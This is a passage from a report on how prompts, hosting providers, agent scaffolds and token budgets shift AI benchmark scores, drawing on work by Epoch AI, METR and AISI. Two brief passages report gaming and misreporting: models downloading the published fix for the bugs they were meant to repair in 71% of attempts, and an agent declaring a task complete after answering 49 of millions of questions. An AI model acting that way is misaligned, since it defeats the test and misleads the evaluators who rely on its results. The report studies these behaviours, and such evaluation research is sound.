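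Many older tests never read the model's answer. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, or search its reply for an expected string. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They scored the answers in the usual way where they could, and also had a second language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the usual scoring put Google's Gemma 2 anywhere between 25% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range can't have a standard deviation below about 3.5. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

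The usual scoring software for MATH, a set of competition problems, recognises equivalent formulas without using a language model. Its results were about as stable as the language-model judge's.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. That seems right for average scores, but less so for individual questions. When human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, only 52% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 templates. The changes between right and wrong answers mostly cancelled out in the average. Rankings of similar models also remained unstable on that benchmark. For the four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 when the judge scored the answers. Adding three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because models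 that are further apart in performance are easier to rank.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five families of prompt wrapper, padding the prompts to a fixed length so that length wouldn't affect the comparison. Sensitivity to the wrapper differed sharply between models, and the accuracy differences depended strongly on whether software could parse the replies.

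The best evidence that stronger models are stable comes from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which compared no prompt, an expert persona and a constrained format on the US law school admission test. On 1,037 questions, none of the eight models' scores differed significantly between the three conditions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also passed an equivalence test with a 2-point margin in all nine comparisons, while the small models passed none.

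The frontier models scored 97–99%, which leaves little room for a prompt to raise their scores. The small models' failures on the equivalence test don't show that they are sensitive to prompts. At 60% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.5 between conditions, the 90% interval for a difference on 1,037 questions extends about 2.5 points each way, so a model would fail the test even if it scored the same under every prompt.

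Epoch AI compared how four popular software libraries run GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark, and found that each used a different prompt template. The default temperature was 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

Epoch AI says that the differences across this range were not statistically significant and that repeated runs with the same implementation vary about as much, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presented the range as a difference between configurations. With 198 questions, one run has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best and worst of four equally good configurations would differ by about 4 points on average, even on the same questions. That noise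 could hide a real effect of a few points, but it is too small to hide effects like those in the Llama 2 results.

Prompts therefore seem to matter much less for modern reasoning models on short questions, provided the scorer works. Epoch AI still expects large effects on complex agentic tasks.

### One model, fifteen hosts

Differences between hosts were much larger. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through the APIs of different hosting companies, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. The Decoder reports that, across 15 hosts, GLM-4.6 scored about 80% at Together and through Fireworks's own service, but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

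Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted any remaining errors as wrong answers, so these scores don't mean that the model lost half its ability at Mancer. A model that gets 80% of the answered questions right scores 40% if the provider fails to answer half of the questions. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare providers. For its own published benchmark results, it normally resolves all such errors before reporting a score.

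It found several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Several hosts of GLM-4.6 rejected requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts | An error message replaces the answer |
| Empty or cut-off replies | AtlasCloud and Mancer ended replies before the token limit | The answer is missing or incomplete |
| Undisclosed length limits | SiliconFlow and Cerebras allowed fewer tokens than they advertised | Long reasoning stops early |
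| Lost settings | Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss from OpenRouter | Low, medium and high effort perform the same |
| Timeouts | A few replies exceeded the default limit of ten minutes | The attempt ends without an answer |

Cut-off replies especially affect reasoning models, which usually give their answer last. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to be evaluated properly on GPQA Diamond, so Epoch dropped the hosts that allow fewer. Occasionally, a model hit the limit because it kept repeating part of its reply.

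How testers connect to a model can affect its score as much as which company hosts it. Fireworks did well when accessed directly, but Epoch AI recorded rate-limit errors and cut-off replies when it reached Fireworks through OpenRouter. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its model scores 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that most testing software uses. Testers who use the standard interface for every model could be under-eliciting some of them, even though this seems to treat the models equally.

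Epoch AI also found that providers served GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, noticeably less well than the established Qwen3. These faults are most common when a model has just come out, which is also when testers want results.

The scaffold also made a large difference on agent tasks. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Sampling error on 500 tasks is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes. But each scaffold has its own prompts, sampling settings and tools, and these comparisons don't show which of them caused the change.

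### Separating the answer format from the scaffold

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tried to separate some of these causes. His benchmarks measure safety, not capability. They test whether a model shows social bias, repeats common misconceptions, agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses (sycophancy), and refuses harmful requests while accepting harmless ones. He collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

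Each model answered the questions in four configurations. The first was a direct request. In the second, ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy then revised it. The fourth, map-reduce, split the question into parts, used a separate model call to answer each part, and combined the answers in a final call.

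ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points compared with direct requests, which is within Gringras's preset equivalence margin of 2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1. A reader could easily take this as evidence that splitting up a task makes models less safe.

Gringras examined the inputs to the worker calls. Most of the benchmarks were multiple choice, but the step that split up the questions usually dropped the answer options. Only 8 of 423 recorded worker inputs contained any sign of them. The workers were therefore answering open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the options.

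He then varied format and scaffold separately. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, either directly or through a scaffold that gave the full question to three workers and combined their answers. With the format held constant, this scaffold barely mattered. The models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both ways in multiple choice, and 843 directly against 837 with the scaffold in open-ended form. Changing the format had a larger effect:

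| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

These differences combine the effects of format and scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. The experiment didn't measure the two effects separately.

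A further test restored the answer options to every worker in the original map-reduce scaffold. Five models each answered 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA. Across all five models, 85.4% of answers were safe when the questions were asked directly, 68.1% with map-reduce, and 78.4% with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4 Maverick. The remaining loss of 7 points may come from splitting the question, but restoring the options also changed the workers' prompts, so Gringras doesn't attribute the remaining loss to a single cause.

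Other scaffold effects did not come from missing options. On BBQ questions that the passage clearly answers, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%, while on TruthfulQA it raised accuracy by 4.1 points. Averaging over benchmarks hid both changes. Another experiment kept the number of calls at four and varied only the review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model, while instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered it for all six models, by 2 to 22 points. At least some of the apparent scaffold effect therefore comes from the prompt.

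Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software and then tested the same model with it. Leaving out Opus's results reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points but doesn't remove it. Independent replication would still help.

The sizes of the safety effects can't be carried over to capability tests. The MMLU result is more relevant because MMLU is a capability test. All five models scored 7 to 11 points higher on it with multiple choice. Options let a model recognise an answer it might not produce unaided, and they make guessing easier. Some questions also make little sense without their options. Removing three such questions reduced the gap for direct requests from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

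The scaffold lost part of the question, and this should also happen in capability evaluations. Any scaffold that drops information needed for a task can lower the score, and testers can find this by reading the input to each model call. But the near-zero effects of ReAct and the critic don't show that scaffolds have little effect on capability scores, because a model can answer these safety questions in one reply, without the tools that agent tasks require.

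### What belongs in the error bar

Widening the error bar to cover score differences between setups makes sense only for setups that a careful tester could defend. Empty replies and ignored reasoning settings are faults, so testers should fix them and rerun the affected tasks.

Suppose five fair prompts give scores of 74, 76, 77, 78 and 80%. Their average is 77% and their standard deviation is 2.2 points. Adding a score of 40% from a broken host lowers the average to 71% and raises the standard deviation to 15 points. A reader would infer from the wider error bar that the model's ability is very uncertain, when the only real problem is one company's server. Most serving faults also lower scores, so including them biases the average downward.

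Testers can look for these faults by counting errors and empty replies, checking whether replies stop at the token limit, and confirming that changing the reasoning effort changes the result. Epoch AI recommends trying to reproduce a known score before trusting a new host. Reading individual answers next to their scores also helps. Gringras found a bug this way that had produced a false 48-point gap in factual recall.

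Even a small number of unreadable answers can change a conclusion. Gringras had mistakenly limited every call to 1,024 tokens. Through OpenRouter, 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through Google's own services. For Gemini, counting all unreadable answers as unsafe made ReAct look 1.6 points worse than direct requests, while excluding them made it look 0.6 points better.

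After the faults are fixed, there may still be several fair prompts and no good reason to prefer one. If the claim is about what a model does under ordinary wording, the uncertainty estimate should include the variation between those prompts as part of the between-method variance, after sampling error is removed. In the example above, sampling error with 198 questions would account for nearly all of the 2.2-point standard deviation.

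Testing with only one configuration hides this variation. Epoch AI runs its own tests with each model's default temperature and an empty system prompt, and it publishes the task definitions. This makes its results easier to reproduce, but other fair settings could still give different scores.

Multiple choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer, while open-ended questions test whether it can produce one, so an average of the two MMLU scores would not describe either ability. Evaluators should choose the format that matches the intended use and report it with the score.

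How to treat prompts also depends on whose results the score should predict. The spread in scores across ordinary prompts is real uncertainty about a typical user's result. A determined attacker can try all of these prompts and keep the best, so an estimate for the attacker should use the best prompt's score on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

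## How much does the scaffold change a score?

Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model has shifted reported scores by anywhere from zero to nearly 50 points. Well-made scaffolds with the same tools usually score within a few points of each other. Most of the big gaps involve a scaffold that suited the model badly, had different tools, or lost runs because of a fault. Many of the smaller gaps are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold.

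### How four scaffolds work

Breaking into a server may take a hundred calls to the model. Scaffolds differ in the text they put into each call and what they do with the reply.

ReAct is the simplest of the four. It sends the model the task, a list of tools and the history of the attempt so far. The model writes a short thought and one action, such as a command that lists the server's open ports. ReAct runs the command, adds the output to the history and calls the model again, until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. *ReAct* (2022), the paper that introduced the idea, treats a thought, which can be any text, as another action the model can choose at each step. A thought doesn't change anything on the server, but the model can read it at the next step.

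Triframe, which METR built, makes several model calls for every action. An advisor call suggests a strategy, several actor calls each propose an action, and several rater calls compare the proposals. Triframe executes only the action with the highest rating. This gives the raters a chance to reject a careless command before it does damage, but each step uses more tokens than a step of ReAct.

In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without any tools. A fresh prompt then gives the same model the plan and the tools, and tells it to carry out the plan. The planner can't look at the server, so the plan may rest on wrong guesses. Information can also get lost between the two prompts, as happened when the map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options. One version of the planner prompt guards against this loss by telling the model to restate the required answer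 format.

Claude Code and Codex are coding products from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR, Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor. Claude Code's main loop can also start subagents, which are separate conversations with the model that search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than ReAct or Triframe do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list.

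*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured how much text scaffolds add to each model call. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. OpenCode, an open-source alternative, sends 7,000. The minimal mini-SWE-agent sends 800 and gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode also shorten the history when it grows too long for the model's context, while mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt.

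These features depend on one another. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a classification of coding scaffolds based on their source code, argues that researchers can't evaluate the design choices in isolation. For example, a scaffold whose tools return long outputs needs a good way to shorten its history.

### Do the AI companies' own scaffolds do better?

METR measures most time horizons with the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds. Critics suspect that this underestimates Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the two companies have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than has gone into these scaffolds. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then comparing the results with its existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

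Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe. To be significant at the usual level, one scaffold would have to win in about 97.5% of the samples.

A share near 50% means that the two estimates are close, not that they are precise, since it would be the same whether METR knew the ratio of the two horizons to within 5% or only to within a factor of two. The result therefore makes a huge advantage for Claude Code unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one, which is roughly METR's interpretation too.

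METR checked two ways in which the test might have been unfair to the products. One was that each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, but Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct. METR plotted the score each agent would have had with smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

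METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own scaffold. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored those runs. METR looked only for faults that had lowered the two products' scores, so any bias this introduced would have favoured them. Even so, neither outperformed METR's scaffold.

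Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Each product was therefore compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model, which is the right comparison for testing whether METR's published results are too low. The measurements also hint at an interaction between model and scaffold, although METR gives no figures for it.

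The transcripts suggest why the products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code realised at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of trying another approach. Developers mostly use these products interactively, so a human would normally step in at such points. METR thinks that telling the agents not to give up early could improve their results moderately. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for coding, which might use Codex better.

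Claude Code made a much larger difference to the same model on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team. After Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Code did far better, they tested it and measured 78% with the original grading and 95% after corrections.

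The scaffold accounted for 36 points of the 53-point rise from 42% to 95%, and the corrections accounted for the other 17. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand, and removed one task because a dataset it needed was no longer online. Some of the eight tasks were ambiguous. In others, the graders had set the allowed error from three runs of their own. When those runs gave identical results, the allowed error was zero, so a harmless rounding difference counted as a wrong answer.

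The fair comparison is between 42% and 78%, because both scores used the original grading. The difference is 16 tasks out of 45, far too many to be chance. But other models benefited less from Claude Code:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 41% | almost −10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
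| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1. The gap is only four tasks, so it could be chance, but a newer and generally stronger model doing worse than an older one is reason to suspect the scaffold. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one.

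METR and the leaderboard team both tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so their findings must differ because of the tasks or the scaffold each compared it with. The scaffold seems more likely to matter, because METR used a plain loop that lets the model work in its own way, while CORE-Agent steered the model with instructions written for earlier models. METR also chose to compare scaffolds before knowing the result, whereas the CORE-Bench case attracted attention because the improvement was so large.

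Other comparisons with Claude Code fall between these two. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks: 45.9% in a standardised scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han found a much smaller difference with the newer Claude Opus 5.5. On 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode, with 90% intervals from roughly 0 to 4 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code had no lead.

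### Do planning and review help?

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one of the largest gaps from a controlled experiment. Starace registered his predictions and methods before collecting the data. He ran five models on 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions from GAIA, the set of tasks for AI assistants, with three attempts per question. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error.

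The study compared ReAct, planner-then-executor and a scaffold called Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plans, acts on the plan with tools and then reviews its own answer. If it judges the answer inadequate, it starts the cycle again. Starace originally modelled Planner-Actor-Rater on Triframe, but it rates finished answers instead of proposed actions.

The table gives the gap, in points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software defect affected some runs, so the table shows the gap both with those runs counted as wrong and with them excluded. The last column compares only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor, which had the same tools.

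| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, defect excluded | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, defect excluded | Level 2, same tools, defect excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The headline gap is 28 points for Opus 4.7, which scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, but most of that gap could come from the tools. ReAct had to operate a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. When Starace compared the two scaffolds with identical tools, the gap for Opus 4.7 was 1 point, or 4 points with the affected runs counted as wrong.

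The same problem affects other results from the study. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. This might be because planning saves work, or because a browser needs several actions to do what one search does. The search tool used each AI company's own search service where one was available, so some of the differences between Claude, Gemini and GPT may be due to the search services.

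The defect makes the size of the Opus gap uncertain, even apart from the effect of the tools. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read, which ended the run. This happened in 314 runs, all in the two scaffolds with the search tool. At Level 2, Opus 4.7 lost 43 of its 258 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater this way. That scaffold scores 70% if the lost runs count as wrong and 84% if they are excluded, which widens the gap from 14 points to 28.

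Starace treats the second figure as the corrected one, but it is accurate only if the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others. The defect tended to occur after the software had trimmed earlier web pages from the model's context, which happens in long runs. Long runs probably involve harder questions, so the model might have failed more of the lost runs anyway. If so, the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

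Starace also ran every model with reasoning turned off to save money, although he had planned to leave it on. This could exaggerate the benefit of planning scaffolds, because a reasoning model can already plan before it acts. Liu and Han found weak evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the scaffold. Turning off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. This comparison covers only one model and 45 tasks, so the difference could partly be noise.

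Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held at Level 1 once he excluded the affected runs, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. He concludes that scaffold effects don't necessarily shrink as models improve. The conclusion is reasonable, but the Opus result supports it only weakly, because the large gap appears only in comparison with the scaffold that had different tools.

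GPT-5.5 varied least, with gaps of 4 and 6 points. Their reported intervals exclude zero, but that doesn't show that the scaffold mattered, because a best-minus-worst gap can never be negative. When Starace compared GPT-5.5's best and worst Level 2 scaffolds directly, the 95% interval ran from −1.6 to +13.2 points, so the scaffold may have made no difference.

The cleanest evidence in the study comes from Haiku and Gemini, whose scores differed substantially between scaffolds with the same tools. At Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points lower with planner-then-executor, which plans everything in advance, than with Planner-Actor-Rater. Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, with an interval of about 4 to 19 points.

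### Is a scaffold swap different from a rerun?

Coding studies have mostly found smaller differences in success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, once each:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
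| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000–843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1–1.5 million |

The pass rates are 0 to 8 points apart for the same model. The 95% interval for the largest difference, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, runs from −18 to 0 points. (The paper's count of failures implies that Goose solved 17 tasks with MiniMax, while the 38% pass rate implies 19. On a test this small, that changes the score by 4 points.)

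An evaluation with 50 tasks can detect only large differences between scaffolds. The published intervals imply that the difference between two scaffolds has a standard error of about 5 points, so an observed gap has to reach about 10 points to be significant. The real gap has to be about 14 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Liu and Han's calculation for 45 tasks is more pessimistic because it uses an exact test, which would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time. The pass rates in Vats and Golev's study are compatible with the scaffolds being equally good and also with differences that would matter to most users.

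Vats and Golev emphasise token use instead. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is too large to be statistical noise, but it might come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figures come to roughly 550 to 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold normally resends its instructions and the history of the attempt at every turn, and even the deliberately minimal mini-SWE-agent has 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, so Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the resent text. Vats and Golev counted prompt, output and cached tokens in the same way for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, and those two differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

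Token use can still vary a lot, and a simple formula shows why. If a scaffold sends *P* tokens of instructions at each step, and each step adds *h* tokens to the history, then *n* steps use a total input of

*nP* + *hn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. If each step added 1,000 tokens and neither scaffold shortened the history, mini-SWE-agent would use about 10 million tokens and Claude Code about 7 million, even though Claude Code's instructions are twenty times as long. The scaffold with the least text per step can therefore use the most tokens if the model needs more steps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, however, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

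Vats and Golev ran each combination only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the scaffold from ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, and measured this variation by repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun flipped 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Swapping the scaffold also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

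A scaffold that is better at certain tasks should win them again in a second run. Liu and Han checked this for two Qwen models and two scaffolds. Among tasks where the scaffolds disagreed in both runs, the same scaffold won both times on five and the winner changed on seven, about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

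Four of the models also ran on a larger set of about 445 tasks. The 90% intervals for eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds lay entirely within ±5 points, so those pairs pass an equivalence test with that margin. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over the four models, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is much better evidence of similar scores than a non-significant difference on 50 tasks.

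This comparison doesn't show that scaffolds in general are interchangeable. All three scaffolds are mature coding tools built around one agent that can run commands and see the results. Unlike Triframe, none of them compares several possible actions before each step. Opus 5.5 also solved 93–95% of the tasks in the larger set, so a better scaffold could have raised its score only slightly.

### Why some comparisons agree and others don't

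With a small sample, scaffolds can appear to differ when they don't. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A study with only the second run could have reported a scaffold effect, but averaged over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

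The larger gaps need other explanations, and some come from faults in the test setup. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1% when the testers connected it minimally to the benchmark and 73.4% when they connected it completely.

Faults can also raise a score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes that a scaffold that comes with τ-bench's airline tasks gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair in 71% of attempts. A scaffold with better web access would have looked more capable, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

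Some faults in a scaffold are hard to distinguish from its design choices. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The model's responses often exceeded the length limit. When this happened, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit and rerunning the affected tasks increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase isn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with this explanation. An ordinary OpenCode user would have this problem, but a determined actor could probably fix it in an afternoon.

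Some tasks depend on the scaffold much more than others. Repairing a bug mostly requires reading files, editing them and running tests, and a capable model can do all of this from a command line. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands, a difference well within sampling error. Web tasks depend more on the scaffold because it controls how the model searches and what it sees of each page. Hardy and colleagues measured agreement between scaffolds on each benchmark, and the web-browsing benchmark had the lowest value, 0.15, while the highest was 0.85.

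Even after bugs are fixed, scores can differ between scaffolds. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. In Liu and Han's experiment, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. OpenCode may help this model only on difficult tasks. But the 14-point lead was also the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, so part of it is probably luck, although it appeared in both runs.

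The same change of scaffold can help one model and hurt another because models fit some scaffolds better than others. This fit can come partly from training. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points in another scaffold, while models without that training varied far less. A company that trains a model on its own product could create the same dependence, but direct tests found no large advantage of this kind for Opus 4.5 in METR's comparison or for Opus 5.5 in Liu and Han's.

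Outdated instructions can also make a scaffold a poor fit for a model. This may have happened with CORE-Agent, and it is a particular risk for long-running benchmarks, which keep the same scaffold so new scores remain comparable with old ones. If the instructions hinder models more as the models improve, the benchmark will understate progress. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team had assumed one scaffold would serve all models reasonably well. After the CORE-Bench result, the team began to consider choosing scaffolds to suit each model and inviting outsiders to propose better ones.

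## How much does the compute budget change a score?

Raising token budgets above their usual level has added about 12 points to scores on some benchmarks and almost nothing on others. The effect is largest in cybersecurity, where AISI estimates that the best models can handle tasks about seven times as long with 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million. Some of the gains depend on help recognising a correct answer, and many users wouldn't have that help.

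Budgets also explain some of the gaps between scaffolds, because some scaffolds that look worse are just slower. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench under the standard time limits. With more time, that gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of circuit design, five scaffolds running GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 56% and 72% after two hours, and between 80% and 86% after six.

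### Runs that end too early

Testers usually count a run that reaches its limit as a failure. This is correct if they want to know what the model achieves within that limit, but they don't know how the run would have ended with a larger budget. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Similarly, when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, researchers don't know how much longer those patients will live. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) formulates the problem in terms of *T*, the number of tokens a model needs to solve a task, and *C*, the token limit. Testers observe only the smaller of the two.

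Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks with 5 million tokens each. It solves 50, gives a wrong final answer on 20 and runs out of tokens on 30. Its score at 5 million tokens is 50%, but with an unlimited budget it could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Leaving out the unfinished runs would give 50 out of 70, or 71%. This assumes that the unfinished runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful because hard tasks probably take longer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) keeps the three outcomes separate for this reason. Standard statistical methods exist for censored data, but if every run has the same cap, no method can recover what happens beyond it without further assumptions.

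Censoring is common. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench had run out of time, with the share reaching about 68% in some scaffolds. The same limit can also affect one model far more than another. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), another circuit-design test, GLM-5.3 Flash reached the time limit in 51 of 120 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

But many runs cut off by the budget would have failed anyway. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents exhausted a budget of 5 million tokens. Letting them continue helped some substantially, but most runs still did worse than the same model answering the questions directly. In 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent itself declared the task complete. One agent did this after answering 49 questions out of millions, with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

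*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of an international testing exercise, concludes that a much larger token budget would barely help one model on the Cybench hacking tasks, but its method cannot show this. The model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The evaluators simulated different budgets by checking which successful runs would have fitted within each limit, so they could measure only what a smaller budget would have lost. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) warns against the same inference for a DeepSeek model whose runs had a low cap.

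### AISI's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect directly in their June 2026 paper. In the main experiment, six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, attempted five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam. The paper also reuses results from two cybersecurity tests, which bring the total to twelve models. These tests are AISI's set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Each model had five runs per task in each condition.

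The main experiment used a ReAct scaffold with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run's history exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, a step called context compaction. The model could submit several answers during a run. In the condition with correctness feedback, the run ended at the first correct answer. In the condition without feedback, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In both conditions, a run ended early if a second language model judged that the last three or more answers were equivalent.

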